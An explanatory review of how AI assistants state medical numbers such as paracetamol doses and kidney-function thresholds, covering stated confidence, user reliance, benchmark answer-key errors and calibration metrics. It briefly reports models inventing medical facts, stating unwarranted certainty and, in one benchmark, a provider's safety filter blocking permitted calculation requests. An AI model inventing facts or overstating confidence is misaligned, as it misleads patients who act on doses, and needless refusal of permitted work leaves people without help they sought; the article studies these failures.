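# Verbal confidence and user reliance when AI assistants state medical numbers

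## Medical numbers, stated confidence and reliance

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are chat programs that run on large language models. People ask them medical questions, and the useful part of the answer is often a number. A medical number is any quantity in the answer that a user could act on, such as a dose, the time between doses, a daily limit, a risk, or a cut-off for a test or reading. Assistants usually state the number with words of certainty or doubt, and sometimes add a general warning. Users judge all of this together before they act.

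Researchers have mostly studied medical accuracy, stated confidence and user reliance separately. Some score models on medical questions with known answers. Others compare the confidence a model expresses with its accuracy, often on questions outside medicine. A third group shows answers to volunteers and records what they believe or choose. Few experiments follow a single number, such as a dose, from the model's answer to what the user does with it.

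### May I take another dose of paracetamol?

Suppose someone took two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) at noon, still has a headache at three, and asks an assistant whether they can take another dose. The British NHS's *About paracetamol for adults* gives the dose for tablets of that strength as one or two, at least four hours apart, with no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, so the answer is to wait until four o'clock.

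The assistant may get the number wrong, for example by giving the interval as three hours. It may also state a correct number with the wrong level of confidence, or a wrong number with full confidence. The reader may then misinterpret the wording, taking "I believe" for real doubt when the model uses that phrase routinely, or taking a flat sentence as a sign that someone checked the number. Readers also may not act on what they believe. A person in pain may doubt the answer and take the tablets anyway, while a cautious person may believe it and still wait until evening. A wrong number therefore does no harm if the reader ignores it, and the reader gains nothing from a correct number after seeing the hedges and deciding to guess instead.

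Even the correct figure depends on facts that the question leaves out. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, recommends a smaller dose for people who weigh less than 50 kg and notes that cough and cold remedies often contain paracetamol, which counts towards the total. The limits also vary by country. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on consumers' dosing questions, lists the US label limits for Extra Strength Tylenol, whose caplets also hold 500 mg, as two caplets every six hours and six in 24 hours. Someone who took a full dose five hours ago could therefore take another under the British rule but not under the US label.

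### Doses, interactions and thresholds

Doses and intervals are the most straightforward medical numbers because they are already instructions. A user told "1,000 mg every four hours" has nothing to interpret and probably has the tablets at home. If the drug is sold over the counter, the user can check the figure against the packet, but only if they still have it and look. A typical dose for a prescription drug may be correct in general but wrong for a patient whose doctor has adjusted the dose for weight or kidney function.

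Whether two drugs can be taken together often depends on a quantity, such as the dose, even when the question doesn't mention one. A patient leaflet for paracetamol from the pharmacy chain Boots (2024) lists flucloxacillin, a common antibiotic, among the drugs to be careful with. Together they can cause a serious disturbance of the blood's acid balance, particularly in people with severe kidney impairment, sepsis, malnutrition or chronic alcoholism, and at the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. An assistant that replies only "yes" gives the same answer to a healthy adult who takes one tablet and a frail one who takes eight a day. Readers can take that answer as permission and act on it immediately, but to check it they would need to know the state of their own kidneys.

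A threshold is a value at which the recommended action changes, such as the body weight of 50 kg below which the paracetamol dose is reduced, a kidney-function result that calls for less of a drug, or the upper end of the normal range on a liver test. The reader usually has an exact figure on a printed report and lacks only the threshold to compare it with, so the threshold they are given determines whether they worry. If it is wrong, the advice is reversed for people whose values fall between the stated threshold and the correct one, but doesn't change for people whose values are far from both. Context can matter as much as the threshold. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a resident physician describes a patient who arrived with a dramatic recommendation from a chatbot about a mildly abnormal result. The patient had not misread the answer. The resident also gives the chatbot some credit,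 since it had led the patient to look at the results and bring the question to a doctor.

These numbers are short, people can follow them immediately, and a wrong number can look just as plausible as a right one. "Every four hours" and "every six hours" look equally medical. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that people who seek health information often lack the knowledge to verify what a model tells them. That leaves them to judge the answer by how confident it sounds.

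### What confidence means for a model

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its answer, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("almost certainly"). Internal confidence is the certainty researchers measure from the model itself, using either the probabilities it gives to the possible answers or how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question. Kousar and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and, for some models, also recorded the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. The two measures can differ, and the user sees only the stated confidence. For example, a model can write "certainly" when it gives its answer a probability only slightly above 50%.

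Those words include hedges, which mark a particular statement as uncertain ("I'm not sure, but"), and disclaimers, which warn about the assistant in general ("AI can make mistakes"). Because a disclaimer appears under good and bad answers alike, it cannot help anyone decide which of two answers to check.

Confidence can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. An assistant that answers 100 dosing questions, gets 70 right, and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. If it instead attached 99% to the right answers and 90% to the wrong ones, its discrimination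 would be perfect, and a researcher with all 100 answers could pick out every error. But someone who asks a single question and reads "90% sure" next to a wrong dose will probably take it. A patient with one question therefore needs both calibration and discrimination.

### Trust, reliance and what experiments can measure

Trust is what a person feels or believes about the assistant, while reliance is adopting its answer or acting on it. Overreliance means following a wrong answer, as when someone takes more tablets after three hours because the assistant wrongly gave that interval. Underreliance means rejecting a right answer, as when someone takes a tenth tablet although the assistant gave the correct limit of eight. A warning that makes people less willing to follow the assistant's answers, right or wrong, will tend to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a fall in trust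 is not in itself an improvement.

Some people also act on AI health information in ordinary life without strongly trusting it. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), a report on a Gallup survey from late 2025, found that only 4% of US adults who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days strongly trusted its accuracy. Yet 14% of the same group said AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider, so at least 10% skipped a visit without strong trust in the information. The result is self-reported and concerns visits, not doses.

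Studies that report an effect on "reliance" may have measured any of three things:

- agreement, where a participant judges the assistant's answer correct or adopts it as their own answer to a test question;
- intention, where the participant states what they would do;
- behaviour, where somebody actually takes the drug, waits, or calls a doctor.

Most experiments measure only whether people agree with an answer or intend to act on it, because researchers cannot ethically tell volunteers a wrong dose and watch whether they take it.

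*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful but limited measurement of reliance. In the main stage of the study, 385 British participants each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care. They then read advice from an AI model and chose again. The researchers counted participants as relying on the advice only if their first choice differed from it and their second agreed with it. They excluded participants who had agreed from the start, so that coincidental agreement would not be counted as influence. However, the symptoms were someone else's, and the choices had no consequences. The measure also counts switches to good and bad advice alike, so researchers can identify overreliance only if they also know which advice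 was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues argue that appropriate reliance is hard to score for health questions, because the decision that matters may be whether to ask a language model at all. Dosing questions are easier to study than most health questions, since a label or guideline often gives the right answer.

### How many people ask

About a third of American adults use AI assistants for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of all adults, 25% use them for symptoms, 22% for treatments and 20% for lab results. Among the health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. In a poll that ended in early March, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026)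 found that 32% of adults had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year. In a later poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from roughly 17% in June 2024.

None of this shows how many people ask about doses. Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire for the June survey has items on treatments and lab results but none on doses or drug combinations. The nearest figure for the whole population comes from Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), which reports an online Harris Poll of 2,057 adults, 26% of whom had asked AI about "medication side effects or dosage". That figure may be high, because the poll counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI tools and found that 62% of adults used AI for medical information, almost double the estimates from Pew and KFF. The only separate figure for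 drug interactions comes from a survey by SingleCare, a commercial firm, in which 34% of the people who had used AI for medication questions had checked an interaction. A company's survey of its own market is weaker evidence than the national polls, but it suggests that the question is common.

Many users report that they verify what they read. In the Harris Poll, 90% of those who use AI for medical information said they take some step to check it, and 41% named talking to a health professional. KFF found in its March poll that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor. For a dosing question, when people check matters more than how many do, because a person can take a tablet within a minute of reading the answer, and an appointment the following week is too late to prevent a wrong dose. KFF also found that 56% of adults, and 69% of those who use AI for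 health at least monthly, felt confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, but neither poll tested whether they could.

### Two cases on the record

The best-documented injury involves a substance rather than a number. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide is toxic when it accumulates. His level was 1,700 mg per litre, and the top of the reference range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations before recovering.

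His doctors never saw the conversation and wrote that they would never know what ChatGPT had told him. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. The man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors thought the passage was probably about other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This shows what the model could produce, but the man may have read something different.

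Later accounts are firmer than the case report. Kopka and colleagues write that the man fell ill after following ChatGPT's advice on cutting down salt, and *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in similar terms. The report itself supports the claims that he consulted ChatGPT and then acted, but it doesn't include the advice he received. An OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Nobody outside the company can establish whether this man's answer contained such a prompt. DeVerna and colleagues regard that gap as typical. A doctor's advice is recorded in the patient's chart and a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, but only the company that runs the model can see an exchange with a chatbot. The user may never connect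 a later illness with the chatbot's answer.

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In the Guardian article *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, Gregory (2026) reported that one of them gave false information about liver function tests, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". Someone with liver disease who sees a wrong normal range may think an abnormal result is fine and not go back to the doctor. It is not known what readers did with the false ranges. One complaint, in a social-media post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, was that the summaries ignored age, sex and ethnicity.

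Google removed the summaries for two queries about the normal range of liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed the removals two days after the Guardian's report. Slightly reworded versions of these queries could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK. Google declined to comment on individual removals but told reporters that it acts when summaries lack context.

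Google has also maintained that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they read. Gregory reported in a separate article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that the company plays down those safety warnings. Many readers can therefore miss a warning that is on the page.

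## How benchmarks score a wrong medical number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Calculations suit benchmarks because a formula gives one correct result, so a program can grade the replies without a doctor. The most widely used benchmark of this kind, MedCalc-Bench, tests whether models can calculate, but a person who asks about paracetamol wants a dose that somebody has already worked out.

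### One patient and one formula

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Creatinine clearance, in millilitres per minute, estimates how well they do so, and doctors give a lower dose of some drugs when it is low. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates it from age, weight and the creatinine level in a blood sample:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

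An 80-year-old woman weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. The top of the fraction is 60 × 50 = 3,000 and the bottom is 72 × 1.2 = 86.4, which gives 34.7. The factor for women lowers her estimated creatinine clearance to 29.5 mL/min. If her drug calls for a lower dose below 30 mL/min, she should get the lower dose, though she is only 0.5 mL/min under the threshold.

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on problems like this. It covers 55 calculators that MDCalc, a website for clinicians, lists as popular. Of these, 36 are equations like Cockcroft-Gault, and 19 are scores that add up points for age, symptoms and test results. Each item has a patient note, a question that names the value to compute, a reference answer and a worked explanation. The notes average about 530 words, so a model must first find the inputs it needs, such as age, weight and creatinine.

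The grading program accepts the result of an equation if it is within a 5% tolerance of the reference answer. For the 80-year-old woman, the accepted range is 28.0 to 31.0. Scores and dates must match exactly.

The first version had 1,047 items. GPT-4 did best of the eight models that Khandekar and colleagues tested, getting 20.8% right when it gave only the answer, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator. Those results are now out of date, but the make-up of the test still matters. Only two of the 55 calculators concern doses, with 40 items between them. One converts opioid doses into an equivalent amount of morphine, and the other converts a dose of one steroid into a dose of another. GPT-4 got at most 16 of the 40 right.

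### Errors in the answer key

Language models also helped to write the reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators and GPT-4 extracted the values, which medical professionals checked and corrected before scripts computed the results. Many errors remained after this review. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute every answer with web search and Python, without access to the original answer. They generally kept a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. Of the 887 new answers they obtained, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. In another 66 items, the note didn't allow any answer, bringing the total to 27% of the whole test. In one case the original value for albumin, a blood protein, seems to have been the patient's haemoglobin. Another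 item required a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed items themselves. Their answers matched the new key on 37 and the original key on 10. Ye and colleagues had picked those items for their large disagreements, so the original key was right much more often overall than 10 times out of 50. The new key isn't fully reliable either, because five copies of one model can all misread an item the same way, and a vote among them won't catch the error. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 62% to 70% against the original key and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new one.

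In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) checked the code for all 55 of the benchmark's calculators against its clinical sources and fixed more than 20 errors. A misspelling of "liver disease" left out the points for that condition for every patient who had it. The factor for converting doses of fentanyl, a strong opioid, from patches to the morphine equivalent was 0.13, while current US guidance gives 2.4, about 18 times as much. A model that used the right factor could therefore be marked wrong.

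### The newest scores

The benchmark's maintainers have since issued a corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, with 1,100 test items. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.7% on it for a system in which GPT-5.5 looks up the rules for each calculator and writes a small program for it, a much smaller model reads the patient note, and the program does the arithmetic. The small model scored 14% when it answered directly on its own. The paper also cites 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran Python code as it worked. The difference between 86.7% and 86.2% is too small to show that either system is better, and both systems are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

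Comparing scores across versions of a benchmark can mislead. When Anthropic launched its healthcare tools in January 2026, it reported a MedCalc score for Claude Opus 4.5 with Python, which Research & Development World gives as 61.3%. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's figures and concluded that the company had probably used the original answer key. A month later, Sonnet 4.6 scored 25 points higher on the corrected version, but much of that increase may come from the change in answer key.

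The test has little room left to separate strong models. Krohn-Grimberghe gave one model the formula for every item, then passed the 198 items it still got wrong to GPT-5.2, which had search and tools. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. If it would also have solved everything the first model did, the combined score would be 94.7%, or up to 97.4% if items with a faulty or ambiguous reference answer also count as right. Only about 30 genuine errors would then be left to fix.

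Models have more room to improve when the question is vague. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) has 118 tasks with vague requests, in which the model must work out which calculation is needed and fetch the values from a database of patient records. Claude Opus 4.5 computed 33.9% of the results correctly. Some of the 23 models tested invented medical facts, and some avoided using the tools they had. A user's question such as "my kidney result is 1.2, is my dose OK?" is closer to these tasks than to a benchmark question that names the formula.

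### Where the calculation fails

To get from a note to a number, a model has to choose the formula, extract the values, convert the units and do the arithmetic. The woman of 80 shows what can go wrong at each point:

- The model may use a different kidney formula, or an older version of the right one. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes recalled a valid version that the benchmark didn't expect.
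- It may take the creatinine from an earlier hospital stay, or miss something that the note only implies. In an item that Zhong and colleagues describe, the patient took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The system failed to infer high cholesterol, and the patient's cardiac risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.
- A European laboratory would report her creatinine as about 106 micromoles per litre. If the model puts 106 into a formula that expects mg/dL, her clearance comes out at 0.33.
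- The arithmetic may slip. Cockcroft-Gault needs only basic arithmetic, but other formulas have logarithms and powers, on which models without a calculator are often slightly off.

A model can also leave out the factor of 0.85, which raises the result from 29.5 to 34.7. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) list this omission among their error types in *From Scores to Steps*.

They argued that a grader who reads only the final number misses many such faults. After removing 108 bad items from MedCalc-Bench, they had a language model check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. An item counted as correct only if all four passed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four only 81% of the time. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored 43.6% under this rule, down from 62.7%.

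That 19-point fall has two causes, which the totals don't separate. Some answers had reached the correct final value by luck, through invented steps. But Wang and colleagues also dropped the 5% tolerance and required the arithmetic to be right to the last decimal place given, up to two places. An answer of 30.7 for the 80-year-old woman passes the old test and fails the new one even if the reasoning is sound. The checker is a language model, though on a sample of 46 questions it agreed with expert reviewers more often than non-experts did.

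An answer that is right by luck still gives the person who asked the correct number. The same reasoning may fail on the next question, because two errors that cancel for one patient may add up for another.

Tools prevent some kinds of error but not others. When Wang and colleagues supplied the formula and had models run their calculations as code, GPT-4o's score on the equations rose from 44% to 64%, and that of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, rose from 43% to 78%. Of the 146 wrong answers that Zhong and colleagues' system still gave, 80 began with a misread note. In the other 66, the system read the note correctly but made an error in the generated program or in conventions such as rounding. In one of these, the program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it matched the shorter word inside the longer one and used the wrong conversion, as it would for every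 patient on hydrocortisone. The patient's dose of dexamethasone, another steroid, came out as 4.89 mg when the reference was 6.03 mg.

Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *MEDIC*, ranked a range of models on many tests and found that the best models at competition mathematics didn't necessarily lead on MedCalc. Strong results in medical exams didn't predict success at clinical calculation either.

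### Almost perfect, with tenfold errors

By autumn 2026 the best models had nearly stopped making mistakes in calculations when given all the inputs. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models, without tools, on the work of medical physicists, who calculate the settings of radiotherapy machines and check the doses they deliver. The subject is radiation, so the results don't carry over directly to drugs. The benchmark avoids the problem with MedCalc-Bench's answer key because a program generates each problem and computes its answer from the published protocols.

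Nusrat also set the tolerance by experiment. He changed the inputs by up to 0.05%, measured how far the answers moved, and allowed for rounding. The tolerances ranged from 0.5% to 2%, and most types of calculation had a tolerance of 1%.

GPT-6 Astra got every calculation right, and Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol each got between 99.3% and 99.7% right. The four models gave 2,100 answers in total, and the grader marked nine wrong. Nusrat read all nine and found that four followed an official report on radiation shielding where the benchmark's problems departed from the report or didn't specify a factor, so the problems were at fault. Claude Opus 5.5 once left out a correction for distance and once used a reference temperature from another protocol. The other three were decimal errors that made a dose ten times too large or too small.

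Three in 2,100 is one in 700, but with so few cases the true rate could be several times higher or lower, and it isn't a sound estimate for drug doses. The kind of error also matters, because some errors are easier to notice than others. A reader would probably notice a tenfold error in a dose of paracetamol tablets, since it would mean swallowing ten or twenty at once, but might miss one in a liquid medicine, where 0.5 mL and 5 mL both look ordinary.

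Nusrat also tested whether a second model could catch the error, by showing models a colleague's result and asking whether it was right. Half of the results contained a planted error, usually a large one. The five best checkers caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct results. In practice, far fewer than half of all results are wrong, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 numbers are wrong. A checker that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,900 raises 495 alarms, of which only one in five is real.

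A second model may also share the first one's mistake. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 20 results that lacked the distance correction, because it also left out the correction in its own calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted six of the 20, although it had always applied the correction in its own calculations.

### Four measures of the same error

A percentage of right answers counts every wrong answer the same. The grader in MedPhysBench gives zero for a tenfold error and for a missing answer, although the risks differ: a patient may take a dose that is ten times too high, but can ask a pharmacist if the assistant gives no number. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.0% on the calculations, but 26 of its 300 responses contained no answer, 15 of them because the provider's safety filter had blocked the request. Of the responses it completed, 98.5% were right.

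The table compares four measures on six possible answers for the 80-year-old woman. Her correct clearance is 29.5, and her drug needs a lower dose when clearance is below 30.

| Answer (mL/min) | 5% tolerance | Relative error | Logarithmic error | Dose decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.2 | right | −4% | −0.02 | unchanged |
| 30.7 | right | +4% | +0.02 | changed |
| 34.7 (factor for women omitted) | wrong | +18% | +0.07 | changed |
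| 295 (decimal slip) | wrong | +900% | +1.00 | changed |
| 2.95 (decimal slip) | wrong | −90% | −1.00 | unchanged |
| 0.33 (units not converted) | wrong | −99% | −1.95 | unchanged |

The 5% tolerance is easy to apply and unambiguous, but it accepts 30.7, which would put her on the full dose. There is still a case for the tolerance, because a laboratory that reports 1.2 mg/dL may have measured anything from 1.15 to 1.25, which corresponds to a clearance between 28.3 and 30.8. Her true clearance could be on either side of the cut-off even if the arithmetic is perfect, and a careful doctor would treat her as a borderline case. Someone who reads "30.7" in a chat window and "below 30" on a leaflet sees nothing to indicate that the result is borderline.

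Relative error is the difference between the answer and the reference value, divided by the reference value. It shows the size and direction of a mistake, but an answer for a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, while there is no limit to how far it can be too high. The two decimal slips in the table are both off by a factor of ten, yet one counts as a 900% error and the other as 90%. Averaging the sizes of these errors therefore makes a model that tends to go too low look much better than one that goes too high by the same factors.

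Ye and colleagues used a symmetric version, which divides the difference by the average of the two numbers. A tenfold error in either direction then scores 164%. By this measure, the original MedCalc-Bench answers for the 50 disputed items differed from the physicians' values by an average of 73%, and the recomputed answers by 20%. The drawback is that the measure cannot exceed 200%, so a hundredfold error, at 196%, looks only slightly worse than a tenfold one.

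Logarithmic error is the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of the answer divided by the reference value. A tenfold error in either direction scores 1, and a hundredfold error scores 2. This suits doses, where the factor matters most, because doubling a dose is a similar kind of mistake whether the drug is given in micrograms or grams. Logarithmic error is undefined when the reference value is zero, and readers need some practice to see that 0.07 means an error of 18%.

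Scoring the decision comes closest to what the patient cares about. Of the four measures, only this one shows that 30.7 would change her dose and 28.2 would not. But it needs a specific drug and cut-off, and the result depends heavily on which patients are in the test. A model that always omits the factor for women will change the decision only for those whose correct clearance lies between 25.5 and 30. For a woman at 60 it gives 70.6, but with a single cut-off at 30 the error would not affect the score. Nor would the answer of 2.95 for the first patient, which leaves her on the lower dose but would suggest to anyone who believed it that her kidneys had failed.

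A benchmark could report several of these measures, since a program can compute them all from the same answers. Scoring the decision takes extra work, because someone must attach a drug and its cut-offs to each patient. Kousar and colleagues skip the formula and ask models dosing questions directly.

### Rare errors, one-sided errors and remembered numbers

A high score on a calculation benchmark is good evidence that a model can apply familiar formulas to clearly stated inputs, but much weaker evidence about rare errors. GPT-6 Astra answered all 300 problems correctly, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 98.8%, so an error rate of one in 85 is still compatible with the result. Averages don't help much, because 999 exact answers and one that is ten times too high give an average relative error of 0.9%, the same as if every answer were off by 0.9%. To find dangerous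 errors, researchers need to count the answers that are wrong by more than some factor, such as two or ten, and test thousands of questions.

A total score also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or all run in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7% on MedPhysBench, but in one type of radiotherapy calculation it left out the distance correction in 19 of 20 problems. Each omission raised the machine setting by 3.0% to 6.5%, so every patient treated with those settings would get too much radiation. A grader using MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance would have passed some of these answers. Similarly, omitting the factor for women always leads to an overestimate of kidney function, which raises the drug dose.

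Some medical questions need no calculation, such as "how many paracetamol tablets can I take in a day?" or "what is a normal liver result?". The model either remembers the figure or looks it up. MedCalc-Bench tests memory only indirectly, through the formulas, and memory turns out to be a weak point. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when the prompt included the formula or scoring rules. The baseline is a little uncertain, because the model had access to Python and may have used it without being asked. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger model, GPT-5.5. When it wrote the calculator programs without looking anything up or testing them, 74% of the results were right even with perfect inputs, compared with 95% when it did both.

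Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark should always supply the formula, arguing that no physician memorises formulas and all use calculators. That makes sense for testing hospital tools, but members of the public don't know which formula applies and won't paste it into the question. Unless the assistant looks the formula up, its answer to them will rely on the formula as it recalls it.

Remembering a formula is still a different task from remembering a dose. Cockcroft-Gault is the same everywhere, while the British and US limits for paracetamol differ, and a normal range can depend on the laboratory and the patient's sex. A model may have seen several correct figures for the same question and has to pick the one that fits the person asking. A wrong pick is also harder to spot than a wrong calculation, because a reader can redo the calculation for the woman of 80 but has no working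 to check for a remembered limit.

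## Whether a model's stated confidence tracks its errors

When a model gives a figure from memory, such as a medicine's daily limit, its stated confidence could help users decide whether to check the packet if that confidence were reliably lower for wrong figures. Researchers have tested this mostly on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, where an answer is either right or wrong, and much less on quantities.

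### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number, which anyone can do in a chat window. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The ratings were typically multiples of five above 80. Such a rating is just more generated text, and nothing ties it to how often the model is right. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, self-rated certainty had a correlation of at most 0.124 with accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

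The way a model is asked to express its confidence can also affect how often it is overconfident. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, an open model, puzzles about an object hidden in one of several boxes. When the clues left more than one box possible, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence about where the object was, and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. These percentages come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they may not carry over to a large assistant.

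Researchers can use answer probabilities to measure a model's confidence without asking it to rate itself. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. This requires an interface that reports the probabilities, which not every company offers. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason, and *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (2025) used self-rated confidence instead.

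The method also works better for letters than for doses. "1 g", "1,000 mg" and "two 500 mg tablets" are the same dose, so the probability of a correct answer is split between them. If the model works out the dose over several lines, the final figure only repeats the last line, so its probability may be close to 100% even when the working is wrong.

A model can also grade its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. Where probabilities aren't available, researchers can send the question and answer back and ask for a rating. Both versions need a second request, and the model grades the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so it may accept an error it tends to make, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Nusrat's test.

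Sampling means asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 replies give a limit of eight tablets, the confidence is 90%. This works with any model but takes 20 times as much computation, and a person or program has to decide which replies mean the same thing. It fails when the model repeats a mistake, because the wrong answer then gets a high confidence score. All eight models that Kousar and colleagues tested were more consistent than accurate, by 25 to 40 percentage points.

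Researchers turned to stated confidence partly because training had made answer probabilities less reliable. According to Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, Kadavath and colleagues found that models had reasonably calibrated self-knowledge after their first round of training. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that further training on human ratings, which companies use to turn these models into assistants, harms the calibration of the probabilities, so they asked models to state their confidence as a number instead. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had already trained a model to state its confidence, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. Xiong and colleagues (2024) combined asking models for their confidence with sampling, and found that stated confidence was usually too high but improved with more capable models.

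### Scoring twenty dose answers

Three scores are in common use. In all of them, confidence runs from 0 to 1.

- ECE = the sum, over groups of answers with similar confidence, of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|
- Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- AUROC = the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half

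AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better.

Suppose a model answers 20 dosing questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 70%, and gets six right in each group. Accuracy is 60% in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

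For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, which gives 3.30 for the group. At 70%, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.49, which gives 2.50. The score is the sum divided by the number of answers, 5.80 ÷ 20 = 0.29.

The 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 24, and the other 48 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (24 + 24) ÷ 96 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

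If every answer is relabeled "60% sure", the ECE drops to zero because 12 of the 20 are right. The AUROC is still 0.5 because every pair is now a tie, and a patient still can't tell which eight doses are wrong. The table adds a third set of answers that keeps the original labels but has nine right answers at 90% and three at 70%.

| Twenty answers, 12 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
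| Six right at 90%, six right at 70% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| All relabelled 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Nine right at 90%, three right at 70% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The third set is the most useful to someone deciding which doses to check, although its ECE is as bad as the first set's. AUROC has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it wouldn't change if the model halved them all. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), on the calibration of medical models, therefore treats AUROC as no substitute for a measure of calibration.

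The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the first set, 0.05 of the 0.29 comes from miscalibration, and the other 0.24 is the score of any well-calibrated set with 60% right answers and no discrimination. Relabelling removes only the 0.05. A Brier score alone doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination is poor, so a study should ideally report those two measures as well.

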